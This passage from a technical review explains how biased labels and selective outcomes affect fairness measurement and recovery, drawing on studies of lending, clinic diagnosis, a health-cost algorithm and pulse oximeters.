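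This assumption would fail if both doctors and the model found severe cases easier to detect. The hidden patients would then mostly have mild illness, and the false negative rate could be close to 40 per cent. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption gives a false sense of security, and recommend running the analysis with few assumptions before adding more.

Small amounts of bias made fairness measures uninformative in their experiments. They trained a model to satisfy equalised odds on a standard income dataset, then allowed 5 per cent of the labels to be wrong and 5 per cent of the population to be missing. The upper bound on the gap in error rates rose to its maximum possible value, so even the worst violation was now consistent with the data.

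Such small errors can matter so much because error rates often depend on few people. Suppose that women recorded as having high incomes make up 4 per cent of a dataset. If 5 per cent of all labels can be wrong, all of these women might really have low incomes, and the women who really have high incomes might be recorded as having low ones. The true positive rate for women could then be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

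Fawkes and colleagues repeated the analysis on 14 datasets, with three types of model and six fairness criteria. Demographic parity was the most robust criterion and equal predictive values were generally the most fragile, although the order varied between datasets. Demographic parity has an advantage because it doesn't use the outcome, but for the same reason it cannot show whether a model makes more mistakes in one group. The results are worst cases, and don't establish that real labels contain errors of the most damaging kind.

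### When fairness on a proxy carries over to the construct

An auditor may need to know only whether a model is unfair, not by how much. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses causal graphs to work out when a test on a proxy can show this. Its fairness criterion is sufficiency, the independence form of calibration by group, which requires that people with the same score have the same rate of positive outcomes in every group.

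The condition for a proxy Y to be unbiased depends on whether Y is an effect or a cause of the construct Y\*. A downstream proxy, such as medical costs for illness, is an effect of the construct. It is unbiased if Y ⊥ A ∣ Y\*, which is measurement invariance. An upstream proxy, such as blood pressure for a later stroke, is a cause. It is unbiased if Y\* ⊥ A ∣ Y, which in this example means that people with the same blood pressure have the same risk of a stroke whatever their group A. In the graphs that Mhasawade and colleagues study, the model's features affect the later of the two variables only through the earlier one.

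| Proxy | What always carries over | What needs further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, downstream | If the model fails on the proxy, it fails on the construct | If it passes on the proxy, it passes on the construct |
| Unbiased, upstream | If the model passes on the proxy, it passes on the construct | If it fails on the proxy, it fails on the construct |
| Biased, either kind | Nothing | If the model passes on the proxy, it fails on the construct |

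The main further assumption for a downstream proxy is that it carries enough information about the construct. With yes-or-no outcomes, recording errors that are equally common in both groups shrink both the overall gap and the gap at each score. The gap disappears only if the miss rate and the false-record rate add up to 100 per cent, in which case the record carries no information about the outcome. But a smaller gap is harder to detect in a limited sample. In Mhasawade and colleagues' simulations, the noisier of two unbiased proxies showed the smaller violation.

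A model can pass the test on a biased proxy because it has learned the proxy's bias. Mhasawade and colleagues found this pattern in synthetic American patient records, using medical costs as the biased proxy and the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased one. A model that predicted costs without using race failed the test on both, because white patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions at the same score. Adding race to the model roughly equalised costs but widened the gap in chronic conditions, so an auditor who saw only the costs would have considered the change an improvement.

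The result depends on trusting the count of chronic conditions, but Boeschoten and colleagues also found signs of group bias in that count. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs at least one unbiased proxy, and that it is unclear how to detect biased proxies without one.

### Outcomes known only for accepted applicants

Lenders and employers learn outcomes only for the people they accept, a problem called selective labels. Suppose that a bank rejects 20 per cent of applicants in Group 1 and 50 per cent in Group 2. In both groups, 90 per cent of accepted applicants repay, and 40 per cent of rejected applicants would have repaid. The bank sees equal repayment rates, but the true rates are 80 per cent in Group 1 and 65 per cent in Group 2.

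Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that parity among accepted applicants does not guarantee parity among all applicants. When equal opportunity is measured only among accepted applicants, the gap is always zero, because the acceptance rate among those who repay is 100 per cent in every group. In a lending simulation, three fairness algorithms that measured disparity only among accepted applicants ended with true gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points.

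A bank can instead predict the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues show that, for repayment rates,

observed gap = true gap + r₁ × e₁ − r₂ × e₂,

where r is a group's rejection rate and e is the average amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among its rejected applicants. If the predictions are 10 points too high in both groups, they add 2 points to Group 1's rate and 5 to Group 2's. The observed gap is then 12 points instead of 15, even though the predictions are equally wrong for both groups.

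The true gap is at most 5 points if the observed gap and the prediction term are each at most 2.5 points. The bank cannot observe its prediction errors for rejected applicants, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate them from accepted applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected ones. They add a margin that grows as accepted and rejected applicants become less alike.

The method requires everyone who might be rejected to have had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. A bank that has always rejected scores below 600 has no comparable borrowers to learn from. The method also assumes that acceptance is unrelated to repayment among applicants with the same recorded features, which is doubtful if loan officers meet applicants and notice things that the files leave out.

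Without such assumptions, the rejected applicants could all have repaid or all have defaulted. The true repayment rate could be 72 to 92 per cent in Group 1 and 45 to 95 per cent in Group 2, so Group 1's rate could be anywhere from 23 points lower to 47 points higher than Group 2's. This interval is 70 points wide, the sum of the two rejection rates.

### Acting on wide bounds

An interval that wide may seem useless. *A First Course in Causal Inference* reports that the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but abandoned them because they were often too conservative. In the COMPAS data, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender was about 69 per cent for white defendants. If 12 per cent of these defendants were hidden recidivists, the true figure could be anywhere from 51 per cent,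 barely better than a coin toss, to 84 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are fairly wide and that the hidden recidivists probably have a range of scores.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, replies that precise answers often depend on assumptions that researchers cannot defend. He calls the temptation to make them "the lure of incredible certitude". *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) quotes his general principle: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." If adding one assumption turns a wide interval into a narrow one, the narrower conclusion depends on that assumption, and critics know what to examine. At the clinic, they would ask whether doctors could have missed 60 cases in Group 2.

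This is a good reason to report bounds, but the clinic still has to decide whom to test. Sometimes a wide interval is enough to decide, because one option is better at every point within it. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show how to look for such an option. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by demographic parity, which doesn't depend on the missing outcomes.

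One method fills in every missing outcome with the current algorithm's decision, which is the most favourable assumption for that algorithm. If an alternative is still more accurate, it is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes really are. Suppose a bank knows the outcomes of 80 of 100 applicants in each group. In each group, its current algorithm is wrong about 20 of those 80, and an alternative is wrong about 12. The two algorithms disagree about 5 of the 20 applicants with unknown outcomes. Even if the alternative is wrong about all 5, it makes 3 fewer mistakes in each group.

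When the data show that the current algorithm can be improved in this way, Liu and colleagues construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and at least as close to demographic parity. The method requires some known outcomes of both kinds for every type of applicant, so it also fails for a bank that has never lent below a fixed score. Where the method applies, it could matter in court, because American employment law can prohibit even a job-related selection procedure if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

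## Training a fair model on biased records

A clinic may still be able to learn which patients to follow up even if it cannot work out the true rate of illness in each group. The decision rule only has to put each patient on the correct side of a threshold, and some recording errors leave enough information in the records to do that.

### Restoring a threshold

Suppose two groups each have 50 high-risk patients, with an 80 per cent chance of illness, and 50 low-risk patients, with a 20 per cent chance. A clinic wants to flag everyone who is more likely than not to be ill, so it should flag the high-risk patients in both groups. Group 1's files are accurate, but doctors have missed a random half of Group 2's ill patients. The recorded risk of Group 2's high-risk patients is therefore 40 per cent instead of 80 per cent, and a model trained on the files, with a flagging threshold of 50 per cent,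 flags nobody in that group.

Halving every risk leaves the order of Group 2's patients unchanged. A threshold of 0.25 on the recorded risk would give the same decisions as a threshold of 0.5 on the true risk, but to calculate it, the clinic would have to know the miss rate. An equal opportunity constraint can sometimes find a suitable threshold without that knowledge, because random misses do not change a rule's true positive rate. If no healthy patient has a diagnosis, then

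P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y\* = 1, Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y\* = 1, A).

The first step holds because everyone with a diagnosis is ill. The second holds because, among the ill members of a group, having a diagnosis is unrelated to a patient's features and so to the rule's decision. In Group 2, the correct rule flags 40 of the 50 ill patients and 20 of the 25 diagnosed ones, both 80 per cent. Its true positive rate in Group 1 is also 80 per cent, so it satisfies equal opportunity on the files.

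| Rule | Errors according to the files | True errors | Equal opportunity on the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag high-risk patients in Group 1 only | 45 | 70 | Violated |
| Flag high-risk patients in both groups | 55 | 40 | Satisfied |
| Flag nobody | 75 | 100 | Satisfied |
| Flag everybody | 125 | 100 | Satisfied |

Training without the constraint produces the rule with 45 recorded errors. Adding the constraint produces the correct rule instead, which has ten more recorded errors but 30 fewer actual errors.

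This argument fails if a patient's features affect the chance of a missed diagnosis. Suppose doctors diagnose 20 of the 40 ill high-risk patients in Group 2 but 8 of the 10 ill low-risk ones. The recorded risks, 0.4 and 0.16, still rank the patients correctly. But the correct rule now flags only 20 of the 28 diagnosed patients, or 71 per cent, so it violates equal opportunity in the recorded data. To satisfy the constraint, a model would have to depart from the correct rule, for example by flagging some low-risk patients in Group 2 or passing over some high-risk patients in Group 1.

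### Conditions for recovery

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when an equal opportunity constraint recovers the best rule for the true outcome. They assume that:

- Group 1's data are accurate;
- the best rule selects the same share of people in each group;
- the true outcome contradicts that rule with the same probability, n, for everyone (0.2 in the clinic example);
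- true positives in Group 2 enter the data with probability k₊ and true negatives with probability k₋;
- a true positive in Group 2 who has entered the data has a probability m of being on file as negative, and there are no other errors.

The features that mark someone as high-risk may differ between the groups. If they were the same, the clinic could learn the rule from Group 1's files and ignore Group 2's. The second and third assumptions together imply that the groups have equal true rates, which is the "we're all equal" worldview read as a factual claim.

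Let s be Group 2's share of the population. With unlimited data, the rule that has the fewest recorded errors under equal opportunity is the best rule for the true outcome if

(1 − s)(1 − 2n) + s × [(1 − n)(1 − 2m) k₊ − n k₋] > 0

(1 − s)(1 − 2n) + s × [(1 − n) k₋ − n (1 − 2m) k₊] > 0.

The first inequality means that the best rule has fewer recorded errors than selecting nobody, and the second means that it has fewer than selecting everybody. In the clinic example, the two sums are 0.2 and 0.7, so both conditions hold. If Group 2 made up more than three quarters of the patients, the first condition would fail. Flagging nobody would then have fewer recorded errors than the best rule, because so many missed cases would count as false alarms.

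The guarantee can hold even when bias is severe. If Group 2 is at most a third of the population and n is below a quarter, both inequalities hold no matter how many of Group 2's positives are missing or mislabelled, as long as some remain. Blum and Stangl compared equal opportunity with three other remedies.

| Remedy | Some positives missing from the data | Some positives on file as negative | Both |
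|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works | Works | Works |
| Equalised odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting Group 2 | Works | Works | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The entries for equal opportunity and equalised odds depend on the inequalities. Equalised odds fails when positives are mislabelled because it also compares false positive rates. In the clinic's files, the correct rule flags 10 of the 50 patients without a diagnosis in Group 1 and 30 of the 75 in Group 2. Twenty of those 30 are ill patients whom the doctors missed, but equalised odds counts them as false positives and so excludes the correct rule.

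Reweighting counts each recorded positive in Group 2 more heavily, so that the group's weighted rate matches Group 1's. In the clinic example the weight is 3, so the 25 diagnoses count as 75, equal to the number of patients without one. Weighted diagnoses then outnumber non-diagnoses 60 to 30 among high-risk patients, so the model flags them. Among low-risk patients, non-diagnoses still outnumber weighted diagnoses 45 to 15, so the model does not flag them.

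Two biases can cancel in the overall positive rate, leaving reweighting nothing to correct even though some labels are wrong. In an example from Blum and Stangl, rescaled here to 400 people in Group 2, 100 are true positives. Two thirds of the negatives never enter the data, and half of the positives are recorded as negative. The data therefore show 50 positives among 200 people, or 25 per cent, which is also the true rate.

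The entries for demographic parity are too pessimistic. Blum and Stangl give a sound counterexample for data with people missing. In it, half of each group is positive, the features predict this perfectly, and half of Group 2's positives never enter the data. The correct rule then selects half of Group 1 but only a third of the people on file from Group 2, so it violates parity. But wrong labels alone don't remove anyone from the data. In the clinic example, the correct rule flags 50 patients in each group, and a parity constraint leads to that rule, as an equal opportunity constraint does.

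### Continuous risks

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, reach the same conditions by another route, which also shows how much depends on the assumption about n. They start with the relation between true and recorded risk. If q is a Group 2 member's true risk, then

recorded risk = (1 − m) × q / (q + (1 − q) × k₋ / k₊).

Under both kinds of bias, recorded risk always rises with true risk, so the ranking within each group stays the same. The most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the records is therefore equivalent to a threshold on true risk in each group. These thresholds do not have to be exactly right to give the correct decisions. In the clinic example, any threshold between 20 and 80 per cent works, because no patient has a risk in between.

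Real patients leave no such gap. Suppose that risk varies continuously, with the same distribution in both groups, and that doctors again miss half of the illness in Group 2. Equal true positive rates then require the same threshold on true risk in both groups. Flagging patients with true risk q reduces the recorded errors only if their average recorded risk across the two groups is above one half:

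½ × q + ½ × (q / 2) > ½, or q > 2/3.

The constraint lowers Group 2's threshold from an unreachable 100 per cent to 67 per cent, but it also raises Group 1's from 50 to 67 per cent. The model now treats the groups alike and misses everyone whose risk is between 50 and 67 per cent.

Sharma and Deshpande show that the recovery result still holds when the probability n varies between people, as long as n never exceeds a limit below one half, that limit satisfies the two inequalities, and the true rates stay equal. They also show that if n is constant, the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient.

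A second extension applies to any distribution of risk but lets the model pass uncertain cases to a human for a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 0.2 per case, the best such model decides only on people whose risk is at most 20 per cent or at least 80 per cent. If it satisfies equal opportunity on those people, training on the biased records with equal opportunity as a constraint recovers its decisions about them.

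The third concerns rules that stay the best choice when all the risks change by a small amount ε. If the best rule is also fair and everyone enters the data, the constraint recovers it as long as s × m is at most ε. With ε at 5 per cent and Group 2 at a fifth of the population, doctors could miss up to a quarter of the group's cases without preventing the constraint from recovering the rule. This allows for much less bias than the original result but does not require an artificial gap between high and low risks.

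Sharma and Deshpande also give conditions under which demographic parity recovers the correct rule. Those conditions seem to hold in Blum and Stangl's counterexample with missing people, yet the correct rule there violates parity in the recorded data. Readers can check the counterexample with arithmetic alone, so it is safer to rely on when people are missing from the data.

### Fair worlds and biasing processes

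Favier and colleagues place such results in the "fair world" framework. An analyst assumes that the true data satisfy some fairness condition and that a particular process distorted them, then seeks a model that is accurate in the fair world. They combine each of two fairness conditions with label bias and with selection bias. The first condition is equal true rates, and the second, which they call "We're All Equal", is equal risk for people with the same features. In each combination, the biasing process depends only on the true outcome and the group.

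The analyst can begin with the consistency test from the earlier section on worldviews, which takes a different form for each combination.

| Assumption about the truth | Test if labels are wrong | Test if people are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal true rates | The groups' possible true rates must overlap | None: every record passes |
| Equal risk for the same features | One group's recorded risks must be a linear function of the other's | The ratio between the groups' recorded odds must be the same for all features |

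The possible true rates p\* for a group a, when labels are wrong but still more often right than misleading, are those that satisfy

1 − P(Y = 0 ∣ a) / max P(Y = 0 ∣ x, a) ≤ p\* ≤ P(Y = 1 ∣ a) / max P(Y = 1 ∣ x, a),

where each maximum is over all features x. The upper limit arises because the share of true positives with a correct label must be at least as large as the highest recorded risk for any kind of person. The lower limit comes from the same reasoning about negatives. A second invented dataset of job candidates gives the opposite result from the earlier one.

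| Highest degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Doctorate | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

If these shares are exact, the men's true rate is between 33 and 83 per cent and the women's is between 17 and 67 per cent, so the two groups could share any true rate from 33 to 67 per cent. But wrong labels cannot explain these data if men and women with the same degree have the same true risk. Men and women have the same recorded risk with a bachelor's degree and with a doctorate, so a linear relation would require their recorded risks to be equal with a master's degree too.

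Favier and colleagues point out that correcting the scores never changes the ranking within a group, so a correction can affect decisions only by moving each group's threshold. A record that passes usually fits many error rates, each implying different thresholds, so the record alone does not show where the thresholds belong.

What a fairness method can achieve depends on both the true rates and how the records are biased. When true rates are equal and labels are wrong, correct scores have the same average in every group, so reducing the parity gap moves a model toward the correct scores. When people are missing from the records, a method that forces the gap to zero overcorrects, as in the earlier example of selective clinic visits.

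When people are missing from the data, Favier and colleagues see more promise in reweighing, a method by Kamiran and Calders that weights the training data so that group and label are independent. The weights multiply the odds of a positive label in each group by a constant. This exactly reverses the effect of selection if the overall recorded rate of positive labels equals the overall true rate.

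If people with the same features have the same true risk, training without the group variable can reduce the effect of wrong labels, but the scores can still be wrong. Men and women with the same degree would get the same score. If the records in the earlier job candidate data missed a third of suitable women, a model that ignored sex would estimate that 70 per cent of candidates with a master's degree and 90 per cent of those with a doctorate are suitable, when the correct figures would be 75 and 100 per cent. The other features can also reveal a person's group, which brings back some of the difference that dropping the variable should remove.

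### Accuracy on the record and accuracy on the truth

When records are biased, a fairness constraint can make a model less accurate on the recorded labels but more accurate on the true outcomes. In the clinic example, the equal opportunity constraint lowers accuracy on the files from 77.5 to 72.5 per cent and raises true accuracy from 65 to 80 per cent. Researchers often describe fairness as a trade-off with accuracy because a constrained model usually predicts the recorded labels less well.

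In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), which Favier and colleagues reanalysed, Wick, Panda and Tristan tested this idea by simulation. They generated data that satisfied both of the fairness conditions above, then added increasing amounts of label or selection bias. Because they had both the biased and the "unbiased" test labels, they could score each model against both, using the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate. With biased labels, fairer models also scored higher on the unbiased test data, so the trade-off disappeared.

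All but one of the fairness methods failed under selection bias. The exception used a parity penalty that measured the gap between groups' scores on a separate, unlabeled sample with no selection bias. Favier and colleagues explain that the other methods removed a gap that correct scores should have had on the biased sample.

Favier and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which only the true rates were equal, and repeated it ten times. A method that trains a model to hide group membership from a second model performed best under label bias but poorly under selection bias. Reweighing did worse under selection bias than they expected from their theory. They have no firm explanation, but suspect that the random forest they used, a model built from many decision trees, responds weakly to weights.

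A model's accuracy on biased records can rise as the bias grows. In Wick and colleagues' simulation, the ordinary model's accuracy on biased data fell at first as label bias increased, then rose again. The clinic example follows the same pattern. The best achievable accuracy on the files is 80 per cent if doctors miss none of the ill patients in Group 2, 77.5 per cent if they miss half of them, and 90 per cent if they miss them all. Accuracy is highest in the last case because a model that flags nobody in Group 2 matches every file in that group.

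Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that recorded outcomes are correct but that the features are biased, separating positives from negatives less clearly in one group. In their example, qualified applicants in both groups score 4 on average in an exam. Unqualified applicants average 0 in Group 1 and 1 in Group 2. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified.

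| Pass mark in Group 2 | Qualified applicants rejected | Unqualified applicants accepted | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, the most accurate | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2, for equal opportunity | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |

The most accurate pass mark in Group 1 is 2, which rejects 2.3 per cent of its qualified applicants. Using the same mark in Group 2 satisfies equal opportunity but makes more mistakes there. Dutta and colleagues prove that an ideal distribution always exists for which a fair rule of this kind is also the most accurate. In this example, that distribution could be one in which Group 2's unqualified applicants also average 0.

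The proof does not show that such a distribution describes anyone's real abilities, and Dutta and colleagues note that several distributions may fit. In their model the recorded outcomes are correct, so the additional errors at a pass mark of 2 are real. The trade-off is therefore real when labels are correct and features are poor, whereas label errors like the clinic's only create the appearance of one.

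Better information about applicants can reduce the employer's errors. Dutta and colleagues add a second test to the example, and Group 2's qualified applicants average 2 on this test while its unqualified applicants average 1. Using both tests, an employer that still rejects 2.3 per cent of the group's qualified applicants accepts 12.3 per cent of its unqualified applicants instead of 15.9 per cent.

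### Modelling the recording error

Fairness constraints correct a record indirectly, whereas other methods explicitly describe how the labels became biased. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) assume that whoever assigned the labels tried to be accurate. They therefore treat the recorded labelling as the closest to the truth of all those with a given amount of bias, using a standard measure of distance between probability distributions.

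If the bias is a departure from demographic parity, this assumption implies that

recorded odds = true odds × a constant for each group.

The analyst can then undo the bias by weighting the training examples, without changing any labels. The algorithm trains a model, measures the parity gap, gives more weight to positives and less to negatives in groups the model selects too rarely, and retrains. Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different mix of people. The proof requires the true labels to satisfy the chosen fairness criterion, so a parity version assumes the same rate of positive true labels in every group.

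Randomly missed diagnoses do not fit their formula, which has the same form as the one for selection. Missing half of the cases in Group 2 divides the recorded odds of illness by 6 for high-risk patients but by 2.25 for low-risk ones. A single weight can still put both kinds of patient on the correct side of a threshold, as the weight of 3 did, but the resulting risk estimates will be wrong.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on five standard fairness datasets. On the income data, it reduced the measured violation of parity from 0.117 to 0.004 and raised the error rate from 14.2 to 16.5 per cent. Without independent labels, these figures do not show whether the model moved closer to the truth. Jiang and Nachum also ran an experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They labelled a random 20 per cent of the training images as the digit 2 and scored the models against the true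 labels.

| Training | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| Corrupted labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Adjusting the model's outputs afterwards | 89.79% |
| Fairness constraint as a penalty during training | 94.05% |
| Reweighting | 96.16% |
| True labels | 97.85% |

Reweighting removed most of the damage, but the researchers had introduced the errors themselves and set the method's target for the proportion of 2s in its predictions to the true share, 10 per cent. A bank or clinic rarely knows the corresponding figure.

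ProbLog4Fairness, a method Adriaensen and colleagues published in November 2025, allows for more kinds of error. The user describes the recording process in a short program of probabilistic rules. During training, a neural network estimates the true outcome, the program converts this estimate into the probability of a positive record, and the training procedure compares that probability with the actual record. If the recording process misses half of true positives, an estimate of 0.8 becomes 0.4, which fits the records of Group 2's high-risk patients. After training, the user removes the program and keeps the network.

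The user has to supply the error rates, either from background knowledge or from a small sample with both true and recorded labels. Learning them along with the network would not work, because many different combinations of error rates and network parameters fit the same records.

In simulations with known error rates, ProbLog4Fairness came close to a model trained on unbiased data, even when the groups truly differed. Methods that enforced parity removed the real difference along with the bias. Adriaensen and colleagues also fixed the true probability of label bias at 0.3 and gave the program different values for it. Accuracy was highest at the correct value and fell only slightly when the value was a little off.

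Another test used labels that came from people instead of a simulation. The data described 856 students and included their real exam results. In an earlier study, Lenders and Calders had asked people to predict from the students' features who would pass, after priming them in a way that produced a bias against male students. Adriaensen and colleagues trained models on these predictions and scored them against the exam results. ProbLog4Fairness had a higher F1 score than the other fairness methods, but a lower one than a model trained on the exam results. When the models were scored against the biased predictions instead, the other fairness methods wrongly appeared to be better.

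The student test still gave ProbLog4Fairness an advantage, because it assumed known error rates. It also ignored any unfairness in the exams. Simpler programs, including one that assumed nobody had wrongly predicted a pass, worked better than the full one. This may be because only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, too few to estimate the rate of that error reliably.

A third test used celebrity photographs and the label "mouth slightly open", whose errors other researchers had corrected. Training on the corrected labels improved the F1 score by about 10 per cent over training on the originals. ProbLog4Fairness achieved part of this improvement. It did best when its program let errors depend jointly on whether the person was smiling, whether the person had high cheekbones, and whether the picture was blurry.

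When the error process is uncertain, a method can prepare for the worst case. Liou (2026), in *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, a poster at an ICML symposium, assumes that group-dependent errors have corrupted the labels of an ideal dataset. The method looks for the model that performs best under the least favourable true distribution, which it does by minimising the observed error minus a correction term with an exact formula. In tests on partly synthetic data, Liou reports better accuracy and fairness on the unbiased distribution than with ordinary training. These tests show that the correction works for errors of the assumed kind, which is a weaker result than recovering independently measured outcomes.

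### Errors that change the ranking

Most of these recovery results assume that bias is monotonic, meaning that within a group, people with a higher true risk also have a higher recorded risk. Sharma and Deshpande state this assumption explicitly and show that several standard models of bias satisfy it. Someone who applies a fairness constraint to real records may never consider it.

Suppose that most of Group 2's high-risk patients live far from a hospital, so doctors diagnose only 8 of the 40 who are ill, but all 10 of those who are ill in the low-risk half. The recorded risk is then 16 per cent for the high-risk patients and 20 per cent for the low-risk ones. No threshold on recorded risk would flag the high-risk patients without also flagging the low-risk ones. If the clinic flagged patients in order of recorded risk until it reached a true positive rate of 80 per cent on the recorded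 diagnoses, it would flag all of the low-risk patients and just over half of the high-risk ones.

The loan simulator described earlier shows that a remedy's success can depend on the kind of bias simulated. Its setting for biased repayment records subtracts the same amount from the recorded score of every borrower in the disadvantaged group. This preserves the order of borrowers within the group, so if the groups are otherwise alike and truly repay at the same rate, a bank can approve the right borrowers through parity, lending to the same, correctly chosen share of each group.

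If the same reduction came from the simulation's setting for real repayment, the files would look identical, but requiring equal lending rates would lead the bank to approve people who were likely to default. If clerks were strict with women at some branches and lenient at others, and the bank used the branch as a feature, reliable borrowers from the strict branches would rank below less reliable ones from elsewhere. Equal lending rates would then give women the right number of loans, but some would go to less reliable women instead of more reliable ones. A simulation that applies the same penalty to all women cannot reveal this problem.

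A constraint can also fail when label bias leaves the ranking intact. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025) prove in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* that enforcing equal calibration on biased labels necessarily produces unequal calibration for the true outcome. In the original clinic example, scores calibrated to the files give Group 2's high-risk patients a 0.4, although 80 per cent of them are ill. In Group 1, a score of 0.4 would mean that 40 per cent are ill. Enforcing calibration on the files would preserve this discrepancy.

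Some methods allow errors to depend on a person's features, but they need other information. *GFLC* (2025), which proposes a way to correct biased labels, describes a method by Tjandra and Wiens that makes no assumption about the distribution of errors. The method instead requires a clinical expert to check a small share of the labels, for instance by reading patients' charts. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* calls mitigation a "crucial unmet need" in cases where both the true labels and the form of the bias are unknown.

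## Records checked against independent measurements

Most of the tests in the previous section used errors that researchers had added themselves. In the four cases below, the errors were already in the records, and researchers could study them because they had a second source of information or had run an experiment.

| Case | Construct | Record | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra care for patients | Need for health care | Medical costs | Chronic conditions, blood tests and blood pressure |
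| Blood oxygen | Oxygen saturation of arterial blood | Pulse oximeter reading | Laboratory test of arterial blood |
| Violent crime | Violent offending | Arrests | Police reports of offences, with or without an arrest |
| Job applications | Whether an employer would call an applicant back if age played no part | Actual callbacks | Random variation of age on fictitious résumés |

### Health costs and health needs

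American hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex health problems. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that affects millions of patients. The researchers had data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, which outside researchers rarely have.

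The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The scores were well calibrated as predictions of cost. At the median score, subsequent care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions,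 so a model that predicted costs accurately had to understate Black patients' needs.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in the label they predicted. They trained on two thirds of the data and examined the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores in the remaining third. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black patients' share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
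|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The paper's abstract reports a larger rise in Black patients' share of those above the 97th percentile, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above that threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be exchanged were equally healthy. The simulation used patients' actual numbers of conditions, which no one could know in advance, so the retrained models give a better idea of what a hospital could achieve.

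Doctors corrected little of the bias, if any. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. The difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The new label removed most of the distortion without a fairness constraint, but this was possible only because health data were available alongside the cost data.

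The researchers and the manufacturer planned to include such improvements in a future version of the algorithm. The researchers also released a synthetic copy of their data, which others, including Mhasawade and colleagues, have since used to study biased proxies. These reanalyses support the finding about costs, but they can't show whether the algorithms that hospitals use have improved.

### Pulse oximeters and arterial blood

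A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, uses light to estimate how much oxygen arterial blood carries. A laboratory can measure this directly in a blood sample, so the true value is much less in doubt than it is for health needs.

In *Racial bias in pulse oximetry measurement*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes. They selected readings between 92 and 96 per cent, which look adequate, and counted how often the sample showed a saturation below 88 per cent.

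| Patients | Low oxygen despite an adequate reading, Black patients | The same, White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| Patients in intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Hidden low oxygen was about three times as common in Black patients in both datasets. These percentages are shares of adequate readings, not miss rates, so they could differ even with a device that worked identically for everyone, if low oxygen was more common among the Black patients.

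Other evidence points to the oximeter itself. In Michigan, a randomly chosen low-oxygen sample had a lower oximeter reading than a randomly chosen sample without low oxygen about 84 per cent of the time in Black patients and 89 per cent in White patients. These percentages do not depend on how common low oxygen is.

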